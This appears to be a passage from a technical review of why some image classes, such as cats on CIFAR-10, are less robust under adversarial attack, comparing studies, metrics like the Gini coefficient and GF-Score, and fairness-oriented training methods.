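Some classes contain more hard inputs than others. CIFAR-10 has as many training images of cats as of cars, yet adversarially trained models fail on far more of the cats. Three research groups reported such gaps in 2020 and 2021, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

### Errors by class

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same small network, a PreAct-ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training. They then measured each class's error rate on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack with changes of up to 8/255.

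| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
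| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. With ordinary training it is 100% for every class, so the classes don't differ. Adversarial training lowers it by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 points for cats. It also widens the gap in clean error between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder.

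In relative terms, the gap between the two classes narrowed slightly. Clean error rose by a factor of 3.1 for cats and 3.4 for cars. A cat was 6.3 times as likely as a car to be misclassified before adversarial training and 5.7 times as likely afterwards. Much of the wider absolute gap could therefore be a by-product of lower overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and built a mathematical model partly to address it.

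Low clean accuracy does not fully explain why the model is weak on cats under attack. Fragile images make up 47.9% of the cats and 28.2% of the cars. Of the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, it misclassifies 73% of the cats and 30% of the cars under attack. The model also makes more errors on dogs than on deer without an attack, but the attack reverses this order.

### Across models, datasets and attacks

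In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same classes are weak in different networks. They set out their questions and methods in a proposal before running the main experiments. For each network, they subtracted the average accuracy from each class's accuracy, then compared the resulting lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

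With ordinary training and clean images, the similarity between any two networks was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet. It was only 0.64 between two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so easy that the differences between classes are tiny. Changing the optimizer, the learning rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where all similarities stayed above 0.97. Five ImageNet networks adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ changes also had similarities above 0.92.

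Benz and colleagues infer that the weakness comes mainly from the data rather than the architecture or the optimizer. This is reasonable, although all of these networks were convolutional and may share weaknesses for that reason. Benz and colleagues also found a clear gap between classes after ordinary training, which Xu and colleagues call negligible. In the ResNet-56 that Benz and colleagues trained, the weakest CIFAR-10 class was about 9 points below average with ordinary training and about 30 points below with adversarial training.

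Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a wider network, with $\ell_2$ attacks and with randomized smoothing. In the wider network, clean error was highest for dogs (26.2%, compared with 24.6% for cats), but robust error was still highest for cats. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, robust error ranged from 38.8% for the digit 1 to 73.7% for the digit 8.

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) made the widest comparison of attacks in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with each of four defences and ran five attacks on each model, including two without access to its parameters. Cars had the highest robust accuracy and cats the lowest in all 20 combinations. Some margins were very small. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the TRADES model was robust on 39.0% of birds and 38.5% of cats, a difference of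 one image out of the 200 tested per class.

Stronger attacks widen the gap between classes, so testing with a weak attack overestimates robustness most on the classes that are already weakest. When Tian and colleagues replaced a single-step attack with PGD, the robust accuracy of a model with standard adversarial training fell from 81.2% to 71.6% on cars but from 41.5% to 25.3% on cats. They also designed a version of PGD that multiplies the network's raw scores by a constant before computing the loss, which gives the attack a clearer direction when the network is unsure. This version lowered the robust accuracy of a defence called hypersphere embedding by another 24.9 points on deer, 16.9 on cats and 7.5 on cars.

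A class can be weak against one kind of change but not another. When Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions such as frost or pixelation, the weakest class was usually dog instead of cat. Under Gaussian noise, the network labelled many images of other classes as frogs, which made the frog class look unusually robust.

Tian and colleagues also measured the gap between the best and worst classes on six datasets. For adversarially trained models under attack, it ranged from 6 points on MNIST to 78 on ImageNet, with 52.8 on CIFAR-10. They compare these gaps with those of ordinary models on clean images, so both the training and the test differ. But the ordinary ImageNet model already had a gap of 68 points, so adversarial training cannot be the main source of class differences on that dataset.

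### Where the errors go

A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each label to images of each class, with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Tian and colleagues published the row for cats, using 1,000 test images and the TRADES model under their modified PGD attack.

| Label given to a cat | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
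| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Car | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

Under attack, the model labels almost as many cats "dog" as "cat". The attack succeeds with any wrong label, so these counts show which ones are easiest to reach. Other animals account for 87% of the errors under attack and 86% without one, so the attack mostly produces more of the mistakes the model already makes.

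Even so, confusion with dogs is only part of the problem, because the model also mistakes cats for frogs, deer and birds. If it had correctly classified every cat that it called a dog, it would still have been robust on only 51.6% of cats, compared with 80.0% of cars under the same attack.

Both Benz and colleagues and Tian and colleagues describe their confusion matrices as roughly symmetric, meaning that the model mistakes cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. In a perfectly symmetric matrix, no boundary favours one class of a pair over the other, and a class is weak only because its total confusion with all other classes is high. Confusion between cats and dogs would then hurt both equally, and the lower accuracy of cats would have to come from confusion with the other eight classes. However, neither group reports a number for symmetry, so some boundaries may still favour one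 class.

### Two classes with unequal spread

Xu and colleagues' explanation depends on just such an uneven boundary. Their model has two equally common classes. The images of the hard class, $y=+1$, vary more than those of the easy class, $y=-1$:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\,K^2\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ if } y=+1,\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(-\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ if } y=-1.$$

Here $K>1$, and the centre $\theta=(\eta,\dots,\eta)$ has $d$ equal coordinates. The classifier is linear. All coordinates are equally useful, so the best linear classifier gives them equal weight and predicts $+1$ when $\sum_i x_i+b>0$. Training only has to choose $b$, which determines where the boundary lies between the two centres. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function, as before, the clean errors are

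$$\text{easy class: }\ \Phi\Big(-\frac{d\eta-b}{\sqrt d\,\sigma}\Big),\qquad \text{hard class: }\ \Phi\Big(-\frac{d\eta+b}{K\sqrt d\,\sigma}\Big).$$

The effect of robust training follows in four steps.

1. Ordinary training chooses the $b$ with the lowest average error. At that point, a small shift of the boundary would add as many errors in one class as it removed in the other.
2. An attacker who may change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can move the sum by $d\varepsilon$ towards the boundary. This has the same effect as moving both centres closer together, so $\eta-\varepsilon$ replaces $\eta$ in both formulas.
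3. The attack moves both classes by the same distance, but relative to the spread of each class, the shift is $K$ times as large for the easy class. At the old boundary, the easy class therefore has more to gain from a small adjustment.
4. Robust training moves the boundary away from the easy class and towards the hard one. This lowers the average error under attack but raises the clean error of the hard class.

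Solving for the best boundary gives

$$b=g(\eta)=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues show that $g$ increases with $\eta$. Robust training uses $g(\eta-\varepsilon)$, so its $b$ is always smaller than that of ordinary training.

They illustrate the model in two dimensions, with centres at $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$, variances of 2 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. In this case, robust training lowers $b$ from 0.56 to 0.35. The formulas give these errors:

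| | Easy class, clean | Hard class, clean | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.76% | 1.12% | 4.25% | 3.74% |
| Robust training | 0.50% | 1.48% | 3.06% | 4.68% |

With ordinary training, the attack does more damage to the easy class because the boundary lies closer to that class's centre. Robust training corrects this but raises the error on the hard class. Average clean error rises by only about 0.05 points, but the gap between the classes grows from 0.37 to 0.98 points. Lower average accuracy therefore does not cause the wider gap in this model.

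The result depends on the classes having unequal spread. If $K=1$, the boundary lies halfway between the centres with either kind of training, and both classes have the same error. The result also depends on training to minimize the average error, since giving the hard class more weight would move the boundary back. It also assumes a straight boundary, although the best boundary between classes of unequal spread is curved. Xu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they trained a small nonlinear network on the same simulated data. They also require $\varepsilon<\eta$ and state that $b$ stays positive after robust training. In the example, $b$ is about $-0.58$ when $\varepsilon=1.7$, so it doesn't always stay positive, but the argument depends only on $b$ falling.

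The simple model does not fit CIFAR-10 well. It predicts that the easy class's clean error falls, but adversarial training raised the clean error of all ten classes. In the example, the ratio of the hard class's clean error to the easy class's also rises from 1.5 to 3.0, whereas on CIFAR-10 the ratio between cats and cars fell slightly.

Xu and colleagues therefore extend the model with many weak features. An attacker can reverse each one because its class average is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Ordinary training uses these features but robust training ignores them, so robust training lowers clean accuracy on both classes, and more on the hard class. The extended model matches the direction of the changes on CIFAR-10, but it still assumes that hard classes are hard because their images vary more.

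### Distance between classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that resemblance to other classes matters more than variety within a class. They start from the same two unequal distributions but move the centre of the easy class to $-\alpha\theta$, with $\alpha\ge1$. The distance between the classes then enters the error formulas only through $(1+\alpha)\eta/2$, and an attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this term. Moving the classes closer together therefore has the same effect on the errors as strengthening the attack. They prove that the error of the hard class and the gap between the two classes' errors both shrink as $\alpha$ grows, with or without an attack.

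In the numerical example, moving the easy class from $(-2,-2)$ to $(-4,-4)$ and repeating the robust training reduces the error under attack from 3.06% to 0.14% for one class and from 4.68% to 0.20% for the other. The remaining gap comes from unequal spread, because two equally spread classes would have equal errors at any distance.

With three classes, the distances between class centres can be enough to create a gap in accuracy between classes. For example, three equally common classes might lie on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, with centres at $-4$, $0$ and $2$. The best boundaries are halfway between neighbouring centres.

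| Centre of class | Clean error | Error under changes of up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $-4$ | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| $0$ | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| $2$ | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The middle class is weakest because it can lose images on both sides. Under attack, the largest gap between classes almost doubles, from 15.9 to 30.9 points. Robust training would not move either boundary, so this gap does not come from a boundary that favours an easy class. For the same reason, the distance between classes cannot by itself explain why adversarial training also widens the gap in clean error. Distance could explain it if robust training discards weak features that help separate similar classes, as in Xu and colleagues' extended model, because losing those features brings the classes closer together.

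Lee and colleagues tested how neighbouring classes affect robust accuracy by training robust models on cats and four other CIFAR-10 classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the other four were animals, and the highest when they were vehicles. The cat images were the same in both cases, so their variety alone cannot make cats a hard class. Differences in variety could still explain both results if cats varied more than all four other animals and less than all four vehicles.

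A second comparison makes that explanation less likely. Across the ten classes of a TRADES model, Lee and colleagues found that a class's robust accuracy rises with its average distance from the other classes but has no apparent relation to its variance. In separate two-class tasks, birds were also hardest to tell from deer, the closest of three classes, followed by horses and then trucks, the farthest.

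The correlation covers only ten classes, and Lee and colleagues measured the distances inside a robust network. A network that fails to separate cats from dogs will place them close together, whatever the reason. The experiment with different neighbours is stronger evidence because it tests the effect of changing them.

Two experiments by Tian and colleagues suggest that cats stay weak partly because the model confuses them with dogs. In the first, they removed all dogs from the training data, trained a new model and attacked 200 cats that the old model had labelled "dog" under attack. The new model was robust on 119 of them. Retraining alone can change some results, so a fuller test would remove an unrelated class, such as trucks, and count how many of the same 200 cats recover. In the second, they reduced the weight of the TRADES robustness term from 6 to 0.5 for dogs only. Robust accuracy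 rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs.

Two classes can also resemble each other because of their backgrounds. Tian and colleagues noticed that the most robust cat pictures had plain white backgrounds. They gave all 1,000 cat test images a white background and attacked the same model again. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, and the number of cats labelled "dog" fell from 254 to 136. Without an attack, accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. In another experiment, they gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, and under attack the model mainly confused digits with the same background colour.

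### Features shared by several classes

A class can be robust even if it closely resembles another. Cars and trucks look alike, and Tian and colleagues list them as a pair that models often confuse, yet cars are the most robust class. The average distance to all classes can explain this, since a cat resembles several other animals while a car mainly resembles a truck. Shared features may also help.

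In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, separate cars and trucks from the other eight classes but don't help to tell a car from a truck.

Their measurement uses the last layer of the network, which computes the raw score of class $i$ as a weighted sum of features, $\sum_j g_j(x)W_{ij}$. The individual terms of this sum show how much each feature contributes. Wei and colleagues average the terms over the attacked test images of a class, which gives a vector $A_i$, and compare classes by cosine similarity:

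$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}.$$

A high value means the model relies on similar features for both classes. The sum of all positive values with $i\ne j$ measures how much the model uses shared features overall.

In a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at epoch 108 and then declined, which is the robust overfitting described earlier. The model's use of shared features rose until that epoch and was much lower at the end of training.

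Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the usual training labels, which give all the probability to one class. Early in training, recognising wheels lowers the loss because it rules out most classes. Once the loss is small, the wheels mainly raise the score for "truck" on pictures of cars. The model can then lower the loss further by relying less on wheels. In one of their examples, the model from epoch 108 used the whole car, including a wheel, while the final model used only the roof and misclassified the image under attack.

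Labels that give some probability to similar classes should preserve the features those classes share. When Wei and colleagues mixed the usual labels with another model's predictions, the use of shared features hardly changed between the best epoch and the last. This result agrees with their explanation, but softer labels may also help by giving hard images an easier target, as in Liu and colleagues' method.

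This research explains why robustness declines late in training, but not why cats are weaker than cars at the best epoch. It also suggests that pushing similar classes apart could do harm if the model loses useful shared features. Counting the images that each class loses between epochs 108 and 200 would show whether classes with close neighbours suffer most from overfitting.

The experiments suggest that the cat class is weak mainly because it is close to neighbouring classes, rather than because of unequal spread, since changing the neighbours changes the result even when the cat images stay the same. Unequal spread may still shift individual boundaries. Testing numerically whether the confusion matrix is symmetric under attack would help to measure this effect.

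### Groups that are not the predicted labels

Confusion between groups cannot explain a difference in their robustness when the groups are not the labels that the model predicts. For example, a model that estimates age from a photograph may be less robust for one racial group than for another, but its only boundaries are between age groups.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call such a difference robustness bias. For a group $P$ and a distance $\tau$, they compare correctly classified members of the group with everyone else whom the model classifies correctly:

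$$\mathrm{RB}(P,\tau)=\big|\Pr[d(x)>\tau\mid x\in P,\ \text{correct}]-\Pr[d(x)>\tau\mid x\notin P,\ \text{correct}]\big|,$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal robustness. In their invented example, two classifiers are right on every input. With the same attack limit, an attacker can change the prediction for 70% of one group and 30% of the other under the first classifier, but for 30% of both groups under the second.

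Nanda and colleagues also compare the areas under each group's curve of robust accuracy against distance, which avoids choosing a single $\tau$. A group with lower clean accuracy can have a smaller area even if its correct predictions are as robust as those of other groups.

They tested five common networks on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by age, gender and race. They estimated distances with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Across all their datasets, networks and groups, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 cases on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest. To check the estimates, they used a simple linear model whose distances they could calculate exactly. Each attack was right about whether a group was more or less robust for 125 of 151 groups. Certified radii from randomized smoothing were right for only 101, and smoothing also changes the classifier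 being measured.

For every network on UTKFace, faces labelled "black" were less robust than the rest, and faces labelled "asian" were more robust. Faces of people aged 40 to 60 were also consistently less robust, and those aged 0 to 15 more robust. Some other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25, were relatively robust in one network but not in another. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the learned model contribute to the bias.

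Differences in age could explain part of the racial gap. Suppose a model is robust on 80% of children and 40% of middle-aged people, regardless of race. A racial group with 70% children and 30% middle-aged people would have 68% robust accuracy, and a group with the opposite proportions would have 52%. The 16-point gap would come entirely from age. Nanda and colleagues score age, gender and race separately, so an evaluator would need to compare racial groups within each age group to see whether race matters by itself.

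Pretraining may also contribute. Networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed some of these biases after one epoch on UTKFace, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none by then. But that network's accuracy was still close to chance, so there was little room for a bias to appear. Nanda and colleagues call predicting age from faces a flawed task and the dataset's racial categories reductive, and they use the data only to demonstrate the measurement.

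All of these networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the results show that demographic groups can differ in robustness, but not whether adversarial training widens the difference as it does for cats and cars. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less than others, although their experiments cover only objects and digits.

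## How is the gap between classes measured, and what does closing it cost?

To compare models by class, evaluators usually reduce the robust accuracies of all the classes to one number. Write $a_k$ for the robust accuracy of class $k$, $K$ for the number of classes and $\bar a$ for the mean over classes. Three common choices are

$$\text{worst class}=\min_k a_k,\qquad \text{range}=\max_k a_k-\min_k a_k,\qquad \text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|a_i-a_j|}{2K^2\,\bar a}.$$

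The range is the class gap from the previous section. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference between two classes divided by twice the mean. It is 0 if all classes are equally robust. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of 0.9 if the model is robust on only one of them.

Here are invented robust accuracies for three models on four classes.

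| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck | Mean | Worst class | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 30 points | 0.25 |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 65% | 40% | 50 points | 0.15 |
| Model C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0 |

For model A, the differences within the six pairs of classes add up to 100 points. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is $200/(2\cdot16\cdot25)=0.25$.

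Model B is at least 30 points more robust than model A on every class. Its range is larger because trucks gained more than cats, but its Gini coefficient is smaller because the differences shrank relative to the mean. Model C is perfectly equal by both measures, although it is no better than model A on any class.

Unlike the range, the Gini coefficient also depends on whether one computes it from accuracies or from error rates. With error rates, it is 0.08 for model A and 0.29 for model B, so model B now looks less equal.

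### GF-Score

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, apply these measures to a certified score, so they need no attacks. They start from the GREAT Score, which Li, Chen and Ho introduced in 2024. For an image $x$ with label $y$, it uses

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\sigma_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}\sigma_j(x),\,0\Big\},$$

where $\sigma_j(x)$ is the network's output for class $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the probabilistic margin from the section on single inputs, with negative values set to zero and the rest multiplied by about 1.25. Shah and colleagues treat $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the $\ell_2$ change needed to alter the prediction. The GREAT Score is the average of $g$ over images from a generative model.

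Shah and colleagues split the overall score by class. The split is exact because the overall score is a weighted mean of the class scores, just as overall accuracy is a weighted mean of class accuracies. They found no numerical error in any of their 22 models, which confirms that their code assigns the images correctly.

The models come from RobustBench, with 17 for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ changes and five for ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$ changes. Cats have the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. Cars have the highest score in ten. These rankings agree with the attack results in the previous section, but 11 of the 17 models come from three research groups, so they are not independent tests. In two of the ImageNet models, the lowest class score rounds to zero.

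### Are more robust models less equal?

Shah and colleagues find that the range rises with the overall score and conclude that robustness and fairness between classes are in tension. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their published scores, which also allow a test with the other two measures. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and runs from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical).

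| Models ordered by | Range | Gini | Worst-class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall GREAT Score | +0.90 | −0.81 | +0.93 |
| Robust accuracy on RobustBench | +0.60 | −0.67 | +0.74 |

Models with higher overall scores have a wider range but a lower Gini coefficient. For the five ImageNet models, the correlations with the overall score are +0.90 for the range and −0.90 for the Gini coefficient.

The range and the Gini coefficient disagree because the differences between classes grow more slowly than the overall score. The model listed as Wu2020 has an overall score of 0.105 and a range of 0.111. The highest-scoring model, by Augustin and colleagues, has an overall score of 0.526 and a range of 0.319. Its score is five times as high but its range is not quite three times as wide, so its Gini coefficient is lower, at 0.105 compared with 0.194 for Wu2020. Wu2020 is therefore the most equal of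 the 17 models by range but only eleventh by Gini coefficient, where the highest-scoring model is first.

The claimed tension therefore exists in point differences but not in relative differences. The worst class usually scores higher in models with a higher overall score, so the tension doesn't mean that weak classes got worse as strong ones improved.

Part of the correlation with the range may come from the score itself, which depends on how confident a network is. If one network's margins are all half as large as another's, its mean and range are also half as large, even if both withstand the same attacks. Wu2020 has a higher robust accuracy on RobustBench than a model by Rony and colleagues (73.66% compared with 66.44%), but its GREAT Score is less than half as large. Robust accuracy does not depend on confidence in this way, and ordering the models by it instead of the GREAT Score weakens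 both correlations but does not change their signs.

To correct for differences in confidence, one can divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to values between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues chose the temperature using the Carlini-Wagner attack. Shah and colleagues instead choose the temperature that ranks the models most nearly in order of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their choice raises the rank correlation between the overall score and the RobustBench ranking from 0.662 to 0.871, compared with 0.897 for the method that uses attacks. The comparison above uses class scores from before this calibration.

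Calibrating on clean accuracy assumes that more robust models are also more accurate without an attack. Shah and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues for this, although the latter argued that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict. Shah and colleagues accept that the assumption may not hold between very different architectures. It does not hold for MixedNUTS and the RobustBench leader, because the model with higher clean accuracy is less robust.

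The temperature also raises doubts about the certificate. Changing it doesn't move the decision boundaries, so an image's minimal adversarial distance stays the same. But if the outputs are softmax probabilities, a temperature close to zero gives every correctly classified image the maximum score of about 1.25, even if an attack can make the model misclassify it at a distance of 0.5. The score therefore can't be a valid lower bound at every temperature, and agreement with a ranking does not show that it is valid at the chosen one. Shah and colleagues add that the generative model must resemble the real data and that the bound may be loose for networks with poorly calibrated confidence.

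### Training for the weak classes

GF-Score can only measure the gap in a finished model. To narrow it, researchers change adversarial training, usually by giving weak classes more weight or by attacking some classes more strongly than others.

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), by Xu and colleagues, splits a class's robust error into its clean error and its "boundary error", the share of its images that are fragile. FRL minimizes overall robust error while requiring that each class's clean error and boundary error be no more than a set amount, such as five points, above the average. Training starts from an already robust model and repeats three steps.

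1. Measure the clean and boundary errors of every class on 300 held-out images per class.
2. Where a class exceeds the limit, raise the weight of that error in the loss ("reweighting") or use a larger $\varepsilon$ when attacking that class in training ("remargining").
3. Train the network further with the new settings.

Xu and colleagues tested the two tools on the deer class. When they raised only the weight of its boundary error, that error fell but the clean error on deer rose. A larger $\varepsilon$ for deer reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error. They still capped $\varepsilon$ at 16/255, because large training attacks can lower clean accuracy.

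Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, aim directly at the class with the highest loss. Their worst-class adversarial training sets the weight of class $k$ in epoch $t$ to

$$w_k^t\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i<t}L_k(f^i)\Big),$$

where $L_k(f^i)$ is the loss on held-out images of class $k$ after epoch $i$. If the loss on cats exceeds the loss on cars by 1 in every epoch and $\eta=0.1$, cats have 2.7 times the weight of cars after 10 epochs and 7.4 times after 20. The overall loss gets a weight of its own in the same way, so that training doesn't neglect the average.

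Li and Liu prove a bound on worst-class loss, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any single model meets it. For each class, the theorem uses the epoch with the lowest loss on that class, and these epochs can differ. Suppose the model from one epoch has a loss of 0.1 on cats and 0.9 on dogs, and the model from the next epoch has the reverse. The quantity the theorem bounds is then 0.1, although both models have a worst-class loss of 0.9.

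*CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) focuses on class-specific attacks. According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), the method trains a model from scratch and adjusts each class's $\varepsilon$ and regularization based on that class's robust accuracy on held-out images. CFA also changes weight averaging, which combines a network's parameters from different points in training. Lee and colleagues' method, DAFA, sets loss weights and values of $\varepsilon$ according to how similar the classes are. They found that adjusting either the loss weights or $\varepsilon$ alone raised worst-class accuracy.

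All these methods depend on identifying the weak classes correctly. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that an adversarially trained network's weakest class on the training images may not be its weakest on the test images. After fine-tuning with FRL, the class accuracies on the two sets agreed even less. They say that methods like FRL choose weights by accuracy on the training set, but both FRL and Li and Liu's method set aside 300 images per class for this, so the objection applies less directly to them. It applies better to Xu and colleagues' simpler baseline, which raises the weight of the class with the highest robust error in training. That baseline's worst-class robust accuracy was 19.9%, compared with 26.7% for FRL with reweighting.

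Jin and colleagues add a penalty based on the confusion matrix under attack instead of using class weights. If each row gives the shares of one class's images that receive each wrong label, the row's sum is that class's robust error. The matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. They prove that the worst-class error on new data is at most a constant times this norm on the training data, plus a term that depends on the network's complexity and the size of the smallest class.

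With three classes and an average error of 20%, the spectral norm is 0.20 if every class has an error of 20%, split evenly between the two wrong labels. The norm is 0.42 if one class has an error of 60%, split evenly, and the others have none. Penalizing the norm therefore discourages a model from concentrating its errors in one class. The theorem covers only simple feedforward networks and $\ell_2$ changes, so it motivates the penalty for large image networks but doesn't guarantee its effect. Jin and colleagues report better worst-class robust accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

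Other recent papers use variations of these ideas. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* criticizes earlier weighting rules as heuristic and optimizes the class weights together with the network's parameters. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses distillation, in which one network learns from a second network's predictions. According to *FERD* (2025), this method narrows the gap by making the second network's predictions smoother for some classes than for others. *FERD* itself addresses fairness between classes in distillation without the original training data. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed regularizing margins.

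### Average and worst-class accuracy

The next table compares some of these methods on CIFAR-10. The PreAct-ResNet18 results come from Xu and colleagues, who used only a PGD attack. The others come from Li and Liu, who used AutoAttack. Cost-sensitive learning is an earlier weighting method that Benz and colleagues applied to this problem. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the mean over all classes except the worst.

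| Network | Training | Clean: average | Clean: worst | Attacked: average | Attacked: worst | Attacked: other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | PGD adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% | 46.5% |
| | TRADES, robustness weight 6 | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% | 53.8% |
| | FRL, reweighting only | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% | 44.1% |
| | FRL, with remargining | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% | 49.2% |
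| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.1% | 64.6% | 48.6% | 21.7% | 51.6% |
| | FRL, with remargining | 80.7% | 71.4% | 45.9% | 26.1% | 48.1% |
| | Cost-sensitive learning | 76.3% | 67.1% | 40.3% | 29.2% | 41.6% |
| | Worst-class training | 81.0% | 69.5% | 46.0% | 30.1% | 47.8% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.5% | 64.7% | 51.2% | 20.9% | 54.6% |
| | FRL, with remargining | 83.9% | 72.1% | 49.0% | 28.6% | 51.2% |
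| | Cost-sensitive learning | 79.8% | 75.1% | 43.1% | 29.4% | 44.6% |
| | Worst-class training | 83.7% | 74.0% | 49.1% | 30.7% | 51.2% |

Every method raises worst-class accuracy, both clean and under attack. Whether average robustness falls depends partly on the baseline. The average robust accuracy of FRL with remargining is 3.7 points higher than that of PGD adversarial training but 3.4 points lower than that of TRADES at a robustness weight of 6. The gain over PGD training could come from the loss FRL borrows from TRADES or from its larger attacks on some classes, since either could raise robustness even without a fairness goal. But the TRADES model is also less accurate on clean images, so neither baseline isolates the effect of fairness on average robustness.

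The measured gain also depends on the attack. On ResNet-18, worst-class training raises worst-class accuracy by 11.4 points under a 100-step PGD attack but by only 8.4 points under AutoAttack. For FRL, the gain shrinks from 6.8 to 4.4 points. As in the previous section, the weaker attack overestimates accuracy on the weakest class.

Some of the differences between methods are also small. Worst-class training beats cost-sensitive learning by 0.9 points on the worst class of the ResNet-18, a difference of nine test images out of 1,000. Lee and colleagues averaged their results over 15 models because class accuracies vary more than the overall average. A later section covers this noise.

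For ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, Li and Liu also show that the downside of closing the gap grows with the strength of the method. The parameter $\eta$ controls how strongly past losses affect the weights.

| $\eta$ | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.65% | 22.6% |
| 0.05 | 47.05% | 28.1% |
| 0.1 | 46.04% | 30.1% |
| 0.5 | 43.98% | 31.1% |

Increasing $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 raises worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.6. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.5 raises worst-class accuracy by only one point and lowers the average by two. Li and Liu also found a limit when they set the weights by hand. Increasing the weight for cats to as much as 15% of the total raised worst-class accuracy almost without lowering the average. Between 15% and 25%, both fell, probably because another class had become the weakest.

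A larger network can offset the loss in average accuracy. WideResNet-34-10 with worst-class training has a higher average robust accuracy than ResNet-18 with TRADES, and a much higher worst-class robust accuracy. Size alone does not help the weakest class. When both networks are trained with TRADES, the larger one's average is 2.6 points higher, but its worst-class accuracy is 0.8 points lower.

On CIFAR-100, worst-class robust accuracy can depend on very few images. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports 24.56% average and 2% worst-class robust accuracy for CFA, and each class has only 100 test images, so 2% is two images. When a PreAct-ResNet-18 was trained from scratch, the paper's own method, which optimizes for an unfavourable mixture of classes, had better worst-class accuracy and lost less average robustness than CFA and worst-class training.

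### Do weak classes gain or strong classes lose?

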